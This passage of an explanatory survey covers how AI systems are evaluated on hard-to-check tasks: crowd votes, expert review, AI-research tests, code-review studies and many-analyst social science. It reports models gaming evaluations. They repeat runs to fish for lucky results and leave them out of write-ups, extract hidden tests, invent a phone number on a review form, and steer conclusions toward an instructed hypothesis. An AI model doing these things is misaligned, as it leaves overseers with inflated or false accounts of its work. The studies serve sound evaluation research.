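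Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on models that had not changed. Across fourteen pairs of models that voters often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Harder questions and changes to the website didn't explain the rise, which probably happened because people had got used to better answers.

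But in 2024, when voters picked a winner, the better model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes. This is good evidence for pairwise comparison. A voter can compare two answers without remembering what counted as acceptable a year ago, whereas a model's average rating out of five could fall because voters came to expect more, even if the model stayed the same.

### Who votes: PRISM and DICES

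The public voting records that Chen and colleagues used include the language of each question and a code for the voter's network address, but not the voter's age, country or views, so researchers can't use them to find out whether different kinds of people prefer different models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the missing information in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples chosen to resemble the populations of the UK and the US.

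In PRISM, participants first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held up to six conversations, split evenly between topics of their choice, questions about values, and controversial subjects. Each opening message usually went to four of 21 models. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 100 without knowing which model wrote it, then continued from the answer they liked best. Researchers can link each of the resulting 8,011 conversations to the participant's survey.

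Different groups raised different subjects. For example, participants in the US asked about abortion more than participants in almost every other region. Model rankings also depended on the sample, and some models moved several places when Kirk and colleagues used ratings from only one region. The different subjects may partly explain this, since a model that handles abortion badly loses more often if people often ask about it. People from the same group also often disagreed with each other.

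DICES, a dataset by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), records raters' judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the US each judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, 173 raters in the US and India judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received about 60 to 70 ratings.

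A dataset with only a few raters per item can't reliably show how opinion is split. Suppose 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe 35% of the time, so the label would depend heavily on who rated it. With 65 raters, that chance falls to about 5%. The majority label would be stable, but it would still hide the 40% who disagree, as the single labels for sentence pairs did.

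With many raters, researchers can also compare groups. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan et al., 2024) analysed 101,286 of these safety ratings and found that gender and ethnicity had strong effects in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A panel with the right numbers of women and Asian raters could therefore still be unrepresentative if it included few Asian women.

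A simple example shows how the mix of voters can decide a ranking. Suppose group 1 prefers model A to model B 60% of the time, and group 2 prefers it 20% of the time:

| Share of votes from group 1 | Share of votes from group 2 | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% |

Model B wins with the first mix and model A wins with the second, although nobody has changed their mind. On Arena's scale, A goes from about 14 points behind to 14 points ahead. This 28-point swing is slightly larger than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

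Collecting more votes would shrink the margin of error, but the result would still be 48% or 52% depending on who visited the site. An evaluator who knew each voter's group could reweight the votes to match a chosen population, as pollsters do, but a company that serves Brazil has little reason to choose the same population as one that serves Japan. Members of group 2 also couldn't learn from either overall figure that four fifths of them prefer the other model.

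### Three ways to serve people who disagree

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) proposes three goals for a model whose users hold different views. In the Two Rivers fluoride vote, an *Overton-pluralistic* model would set out the range of reasonable answers, including the case for preventing tooth decay and the case for leaving the choice to residents. A *steerable* model would adapt to a stated view, so a resident who puts personal choice first could ask for the best argument from that position. A *distributionally pluralistic* model would give answers in proportion to the population's views, so if 60% of residents favoured fluoride, about 60% of its answers would too.

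Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) tested the first goal in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. About 1,200 people, chosen to resemble the US population, judged how well answers from eight models to 60 questions represented their own views. The score is the share of distinct viewpoints an answer covers. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, so a typical answer left many people feeling unrepresented. A perfect score isn't always desirable, because it could require false balance when some people hold a view that the evidence has ruled out.

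Tests of the other two goals suggest that the usual training of chatbots can make them worse at meeting those goals. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen et al., 2025) used more than 90 tasks that required models to adapt to particular people or match a spread of answers. Training models to follow instructions helped them use what they knew but made them worse at adapting to new preferences given in the prompt. Further training on varied data often reversed the loss. *SimBench* (Hu et al., 2025) compared models' predictions with the spread of real people's answers in 20 datasets. The best model scored 40.8 out of 100, and models had particular trouble predicting the answers of specific demographic groups. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

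In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues against reducing varied preferences to a single win rate. Johnson's benchmark compares a model's answers with those in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion and family. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, PaLM, a Google model from 2022, was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands.

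Such comparisons need care because a model's apparent values can depend on how a question is worded. Another early Google model, LaMDA, gave different answers about the importance of family when the question used "not important" instead of "unimportant". Johnson therefore averages the results across several versions of each question.

### Professionals as judges: GDPval

For some work, relevant experience is a good reason to trust one judge over another. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on work products from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, engineering designs and spreadsheets. Professionals wrote the 1,320 tasks from their own work. They had an average of 14 years of experience, according to Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

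For each task, a professional and a model each produce a piece of work, and other experts in the same occupation compare the two without knowing which is which. This is again a pairwise comparison, but the judges know the job, and the standard is a human professional's work. In the original test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Three months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

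The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time on a set of 220 tasks. Ignoring ties and assuming 50% agreement by chance, that is a kappa of roughly 0.4, about the same as for physicians applying HealthBench's criteria. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the rate at which they agreed with each other, but a grader could exceed that rate. If the experts split in the same proportion on every task, a grader that always gave the more popular verdict would match a single expert about 82% of the time.

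Appearance also mattered to the professionals who graded work in GDPval. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on the look of its work, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A client may reasonably care about both, but the graders give one verdict on the whole piece of work, so a company that mainly needs correct figures could choose the wrong model by following the win rate.

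## AI research: a measured gain and a reviewer's verdict

GDPval's judges could compare a model's work with a professional's attempt at the same task. Research is harder to judge this way because it is supposed to produce something new. In 2026, two groups tried different solutions. Epoch AI picked a discovery that people had already made but the models had never seen, and measured how much of its benefit the models could match. A team mainly at Princeton University gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results.

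### Rediscovering a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch's test, which is called InnovationEval. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPUs) and no internet access. They had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing baseline. Their score was the share of SDPO's improvement that they achieved:

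share = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 53.5 would achieve 35% of the gain. Sol's method achieved that share on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the share fell to 15%, or a score of 51.5 in this example. Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline.

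A program can do the division, but people had to decide which gains to count. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. This gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck, much as testing many private variants did on Arena. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new their methods were, although the models' reasoning showed that they had borrowed from existing work.

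Newer models came out before Epoch had finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so they no longer had to discover the idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text, so knowing the idea was not enough. Astra's score also shows that Epoch will need a new discovery to test each generation of models.

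### Reviewing the answer to an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the central question of a good unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the original authors then review its work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

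The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One asked whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other asked for a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate, even though nobody yet knows the correct answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credits for experiments. The authors gave these scores:

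| Criterion | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agent tested several of the model's internal signals for the detector, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, knew from experience that these particular signals don't work, but called the conclusion a "'proof by example' fallacy". The agent also proposed a detector that doesn't use the model's internals. It scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but 0.60 on real data, where guessing would score 0.5.

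For the personality paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed. Other researchers can check both objections without sharing the reviewers' tastes, but the marks for significance are more open to dispute.

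The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents' own model judges never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. An outside model judge, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this lenient verdict too much weight. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

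Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Sol managed its money differently, spending its whole budget in just over two days, but most of the other failures recurred.

Before the main runs, the team asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the authors would give at least a weak accept. Eleven answered a question about execution, and nine of them expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen.

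### What each test can miss

Under InnovationEval, a discovery earns no credit if it helps only with something other than the chosen measure. People had already picked the problem and decided what would count as progress, which is a large part of research. The 15% figure is not a comparison with a typical researcher, because SDPO is a published success and other human teams given the same problem and budget might have failed too.

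Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch tested the limited version, the result may understate what the underlying model can do.

A shadow evaluation can recognise an unexpected discovery, but it relies on a few people's opinions. The reviewers co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They did not review a human's paper under the same conditions, so there is no baseline for how harsh they were.

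Ordinary peer review hides the authors' names but has other faults. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that get in. The scores here, 1 and 2 out of 6, are far enough from the borderline that ordinary variation between reviewers probably didn't decide the outcome.

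GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently in the two studies. In Epoch's test, it inflated its score and didn't disclose the repeated runs. In the repeat of the detector task, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. A model may be more likely to repeat runs until it gets a lucky result when it is given a number to beat than when it is asked for a good paper. This is tentative, because each team ran the model on only one problem and the teams gave it different instructions.

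Both tests also have the agent work mostly alone, while many researchers work alongside one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of people working with a model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 as they tried to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A model that can't finish a research project alone may therefore still save a researcher a lot of time. The pilot again used a task with a measurable result, so it doesn't show whether the people with Fable 5 would have chosen better research questions.

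### Open-world evaluations

Shadow evaluations belong to a wider group of tests. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, define an *open-world evaluation* by five loose criteria:

- It takes place in a real setting, such as a working app store.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle.
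- Researchers judge the result mainly by reading the logs, the record of what the agent did.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five. Anthropic's test of whether Claude could build a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a computer, took place in a closed environment but was otherwise a good fit.

The paper also introduced CRUX, a project by 17 researchers to run such evaluations regularly. In its first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than publishing the app, which required the agent to sign it, put a privacy policy on a web page, fill in Apple's forms and pass Apple's review.

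The agent succeeded after two errors. It forgot where it had stored the right login details, and it invented a phone number for the review form. One error required a person to step in. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on repeatedly checking the app's status. An automatic test that looked for the app in the store would have recorded a success and missed both the false phone number and the waste. The researchers told Apple about the result a month before they published it, because cheap agents could flood the store with spam.

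Human help makes this a test of what an agent can do under good conditions. On a benchmark, an agent may fail because it can't pass a CAPTCHA, which reveals little about the ability being tested. An evaluator running one long task can clear the obstacle and let the agent continue. The result is an early warning of what might soon be common rather than an estimate of average performance.

A single success shows that a task is possible, but one trial is weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. An agent that can publish an app only 20% of the time could still pass a single test. Failures are also hard to interpret. An agent that could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, as the median forecaster expected, would still have a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of failing twice in a row. The two rejections are stronger evidence of inability than this calculation suggests, because neither paper came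 close to acceptance, but they can't rule out occasional successes.

Repeating the test is also difficult. Another team might help the agent at different moments, and an unpublished paper works as a test only until it is published. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance how much help people may give, and releasing the logs. Logs still need interpretation, and Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether their agents had lacked creativity, shown poor judgement or become locked into an early belief. They published that disagreement and most of the raw material, but withheld the logs for the detector task because the human paper was still unpublished.

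### Code that passes its tests

Software seems easier to check than a research paper, because a program can run the code. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses real problems reported in open-source projects and counts a fix as correct if the code then passes the project's tests. METR (2026) asked whether maintainers, the people who run such projects, would accept these fixes. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

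METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, but they approved only 68% of them. Most of the rest were close to acceptable, so the maintainers probably disagreed mainly about finishing touches. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its fixes approved would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were not fit to merge into the project's main code. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the reported problem.

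The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would usually revise a fix after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was also from 2025. The result therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what models can do, but it does show that passing the tests is different from solving the problem well enough to use, and that a test score can badly overstate how often models do the latter.

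Tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI found that this happens in some coding benchmarks because the original programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change. METR examined a small sample of fixes that had failed their tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 problems.

A capable model can also cheat on the test. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June, the model sometimes extracted information about hidden tests, and in one case found hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Even with automatic scoring, people still had to judge what counted as solving the task.

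### Is the gap growing?

These studies have become part of a dispute about where AI progress is heading. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They regard AI as a transformative technology, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. Todd thinks that people who emphasise this gap confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. In his view, checkability is a matter of degree, the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, though more slowly, and skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on the tasks that are harder to check.

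There is good evidence that a gap exists. Agents that could run hundreds of experiments could not write an acceptable paper, and fixes that passed every test often failed review. The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker, because showing growth requires measuring both kinds of task over time. In METR's measurements, models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the work than when automatic tests did, but the margin of error was wide. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with a gap that is widening, steady or closing.

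Whether a gap grows can also depend on how it is measured. Suppose a model's pass rate on automatic tests rises from 90% to 99%, while its approval rate from reviewers rises from 30% to 45%. The gap between the two rates has narrowed from 60 points to 54. But test failures have fallen by nine tenths and rejections by reviewers by only about a fifth, so one could also accurately say that the gap has grown.

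Todd has better evidence of improvement over time, including the rising LMCA scores. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Specific weaknesses can also disappear quickly. Kirgis and colleagues cited an experiment in which leading models did not improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 now improve substantially over ten games.

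But several of these results come from making a hard-to-check skill easier to check. A board game, for example, has rules and an outcome. Todd also cites a benchmark of research taste, the ability to pick good problems and to design and interpret experiments. The benchmark rewards a model for reaching a given level of performance with less computing. This is a sensible measure of efficient experiments, but someone else has already chosen the goal. The benchmark also wouldn't reveal the mistake in the detector paper, where the agent drew far too broad a conclusion from a few failed attempts.

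Other examples rely on popularity. Todd notes that books with substantial AI-written text now earn about 10% of book revenue, and that readers in a *New York Times* quiz preferred AI passages to ones by famous authors more than half the time. Sales and votes show that people want the product, but they don't establish that the writing is as good, just as Arena's votes didn't establish that answers were accurate.

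The sceptical evidence has similar weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan helped design the shadow evaluations, and the paper states that some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They chose the two papers and how to describe the failures. An optimistic team might have chosen narrower questions and reported how much of the work the agents completed. In both cases, people who dispute the conclusion can also reasonably dispute the score.

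Todd's claim about degrees holds up fairly well in these studies. Even Epoch's numerical score needed people to examine the work, and the reviewers of the open-ended papers raised objections that others could check. The agents' own model judges also spotted many of the same faults. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research could help train better researchers, much as exact checking has helped in mathematics. But they can't tell whether these judges were reliable, because both papers were bad and a judge that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The medical rubric experiments give another reason for caution, since a model trained against a flawed judge can raise its score while its answers get worse.

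Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with stronger models. If they also included papers by human researchers and hid who wrote each one, they could find out how often human papers fail the same review and whether the model judges pass papers that deserve it.

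## Social science: when experts with the same data reach different answers

The reviewers who rejected the two AI-written papers found faults that other researchers could check. In social science, however, two researchers can analyze the same data and reach opposite conclusions without either making a clear mistake. An evaluator may therefore have no reference answer against which to judge an AI system's analysis.

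### What the data leave open

Suppose researchers want to know whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions. They have these invented figures for two countries:

| Country | Year | Immigrants (share of population) | Support for social policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1996 | 5% | 60% |
| A | 2016 | 10% | 57% |
| B | 1996 | 15% | 75% |
| B | 2016 | 20% | 72% |

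In both years, the country with more immigrants has more support, so comparing the countries suggests that immigration goes with higher support. Within each country, support fell as the share of immigrants rose, so comparing the years suggests the opposite. Both calculations are correct. The comparison between countries would mislead if country B's welfare state had always been more popular for unrelated reasons, and the comparison over time would mislead if something else, such as a tax rise, had reduced support in both countries. The data in the table are not enough to determine which comparison is better, so the analyst has to judge.

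Real analysts face many more choices. They can measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country (the stock) or by how fast that number is changing (the flow). They can look at support for pensions or for housing, include or leave out Eastern Europe, and adjust for unemployment or not. Five choices with two options each allow 32 different analyses.

### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

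In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. All the teams used an international survey that covered 31 countries and up to five years between 1985 and 2016, with six questions about what governments should provide, including jobs, health care and pensions. Most of the researchers were experienced, and 83% had taught data analysis.

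The organisers tried to remove any incentive to look for a striking result. Every team that finished became a co-author whatever it found, and each submitted a plan before running its analysis. The teams first reproduced an earlier study of the same question, which had found no clear effect.

Seventy-one teams fitted 1,253 statistical models to the data. Slightly more than half of the resulting estimates were not significantly different from zero. A quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. If immigration had no effect and the teams' margins of error had covered every source of uncertainty, only about 5% of the estimates should have been significant.

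The teams' written conclusions also differed. Some teams gave separate conclusions for the stock and the flow of immigrants, for a total of 89. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data couldn't test it. Rejecting the hypothesis generally meant finding no clear effect rather than the opposite effect, so the disagreement was milder than it sounds. But teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

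Expecting to find the source of the differences, Breznau and colleagues catalogued the decisions behind every model and analysed the 107 that at least three teams had made. These decisions explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' traits, such as their expertise and attitudes to immigration, explained at most 1.2%. In all, 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained.

In an earlier study from 2018, 29 teams used the same dataset to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026).

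### A dispute about the researchers' politics

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the immigration data and reached a different conclusion about the influence of researchers' attitudes. The 2022 analysis compared teams with different attitudes while holding their design choices fixed. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect of politics, because attitudes may influence the estimates through those choices. When they did not hold design choices fixed, they found that pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. Combinations of five design choices accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

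Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, object that this result depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. When they corrected it, the effect of politics was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was such an error.

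Each side also tried many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88.2% of 883 versions, using a fairly lenient threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl found none in 81 of 84, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Researchers studying why analysts disagree therefore have the same kind of disagreement themselves. The evidence for a political effect looks fairly weak so far, because the groups' average estimates differed little before adjustment for the researchers' disciplines, and only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration.

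### AI agents as the analysts

Coordinating dozens of research teams takes months or years, while an AI agent can complete an analysis in minutes, so researchers have begun repeating these studies with agents. One question is whether the agents would all choose the same method.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration task to two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex produced 359. Like the human teams, both agents found mostly non-significant effects, with some significant ones in each direction. None of the agents' statistical models exactly matched any from a sample of 20 human teams.

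Codex's statistical models, however, resembled each other much more closely than the human teams' did, and both Codex and Claude Code included Eastern Europe less often than the human teams. Of Claude Code's estimates, 3.8% were significantly positive, compared with 19.4% for the sampled human teams. A large set of AI analyses may therefore leave out results that human experts would reach.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents answer six questions about ten years of trading in a large American investment fund. One question was how trading volume had changed, and the middle half of the agents' answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that used the same unit, the range was at most 0.25 points.

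Gao and Xiao then gave the agents written reviews from other AI agents and let them revise their work. The spread of answers hardly changed after these reviews, but it shrank sharply once the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. This agreement is poor evidence that the answers had improved, since the agents were no longer working independently.

### Beliefs and instructions

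Bertran and colleagues tested how easily a user can steer the result. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, including the one about referees, and specified in advance what quantity each agent had to estimate. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect, while telling agents to search for supporting results had a much larger one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the strongest encouragement to search than under the most sceptical instruction.

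Alizadeh and colleagues separated an agent's estimates from its conclusion. They first told the agents to act as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and the average estimates barely moved. In another test, they told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis:

| Agent and instruction | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that supported the hypothesis |
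|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to favour the hypothesis | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed only slightly between the two instructions, but nearly all of its conclusions switched, mainly because it left out any rule for what would count as support. With the neutral instruction, ten of its 20 conclusions cited a rule from its plan, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Only two did with the other instruction. An evaluator who looked only at the estimates would have missed most of the change.

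A stated belief had more effect in Miao, Pritchard and Zou's experiment in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). They gave some agents a pro-immigration view and others an anti-immigration view, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The gap between the two groups' reported effects was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views, though Auspurg and Brüderl dispute the human gap.

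The two groups of agents had almost identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration was unrelated to people's attitudes.

These two experiments may have reached different results because the researchers measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs and looked at the one result each agent picked from 100. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral instruction, averaged the results of everything the agent had run, and used newer models. In either case, an evaluator needs to see what an agent tried as well as what it reported.

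### Are some analyses simply worse?

A sceptic could reply that these studies exaggerate how much experts disagree, because they combine analyses of different quality and answers to different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the 73 teams tested several hypotheses, since they could choose among six measures of support and at least two of immigration. If immigration reduced support for public housing but left support for pensions unchanged, two teams could report different effects and both be right.

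Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best possible test. This is a fair defence of the study, but Engzell's point still affects what the spread means. Some of the spread comes from a vague hypothesis, just as some of the spread in trading volume came from not specifying dollars or shares. A more precise question would remove that part of the spread.

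Some of the analyses also appear to have been worse than others. Participants in the 2022 study rated descriptions of other teams' models without knowing whose they were or what results they gave. Borjas and Breznau report average standardised ratings of 0.35 for teams with moderate views on immigration, 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. But the raters may just have preferred conventional methods, and Borjas and Breznau accept that an unconventional model could be closer to the truth. Human teams with more expertise also didn't get more similar results, which counts against the idea that weak analysts caused most of the spread.

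Bad work is easier to identify when AI agents do the analysis. Bertran and colleagues had a language model audit the full record of each analysis, and it rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. Removing these analyses narrowed the differences in results between agents given different instructions but did not eliminate them. A raw count of conclusions therefore includes work that nobody should rely on, but analyses that pass a reasonable check can still disagree.

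### What an evaluator can still score

Some parts of an analysis have a reference answer. An evaluator can run the code and check whether it reproduces a published result from the original data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a "minimal but necessary" benchmark for AI systems that take part in research.

Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 numbers from the earlier immigration study. With the original code, both agents matched all of them. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the numbers and Codex for 78%, but both matched the exact figures about 1% of the time or less. The main obstacle was information missing from the published text, which didn't explain, for example, how the researchers had treated 999,996, a code for people who had not stated their income.

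A published number can also be wrong. One result in the earlier study had two stars for significance when its own statistics justified only one, so an agent that correctly reported one star would not match the published result. Testing the claim on new data would be more informative, but *ReplicatorBench* (2026) reports that agents struggle to find the data, although they can design and run such tests well.

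Whether the method suits the question is harder to score. Miao and colleagues asked reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields to look for major errors in 40 of the AI analyses, with three reviewers for each. Thirty-one analyses, including some with opposite conclusions, passed with at least two of their three reviewers. But the reviewers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a measure similar to kappa that depends less on how common each verdict is. An AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40, fewer than the 31 that a reviewer who passed everything would have matched.

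These reviewers read a summary of the final analysis, as readers of a journal would, so they couldn't see the other 99 models the agent had tried. Bertran and colleagues' auditor could read the full record, and it rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to search for support, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Reading the full record probably helps an evaluator catch selective reporting, although the agents in the two studies also had different instructions.

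An evaluator can also check whether a conclusion is as uncertain as it should be. Gao and Xiao had agents list the defensible analysis choices for ten published papers, discard invalid ones, and run the remaining combinations. The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers, so every paper would have passed a test of reproduction alone. But the share of valid analyses in which a main result kept both its direction and significance ranged from 0% to 78%.

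These percentages depend on which choices the agents listed and accepted. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 analytical decisions recovered in Bertran and colleagues' work fell outside their prepared list, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which applies a similar method to a larger set of papers, acknowledges that only one AI auditor rated the choices for each paper, and that the agents may have remembered published papers instead of doing the analysis afresh.

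Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among acceptable analyses of the same data. If r is the reported result, then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(result ≤ r) and P(result ≥ r)

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 acceptable analyses, and 15 of them give a result at least as negative as the reported one. The m-value is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. It measures how unusual the result is across acceptable methods applied to the same data, whereas the p-value measures how unusual the result would be across repeated samples analyzed with the same method if there were no real effect. A result can therefore have a very small p-value and still depend on an unusual choice of method.

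For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used 4,392 AI-generated analyses that had passed AI review. About 71% gave a negative estimate, but the central 95% ranged from strongly significant negative results to significant positive ones. Among the human teams' analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the AI-generated set. Miao and colleagues regard this as a sign of selective reporting. Another possible reason is that about a fifth of the human analyses used methods missing from the AI-generated set.

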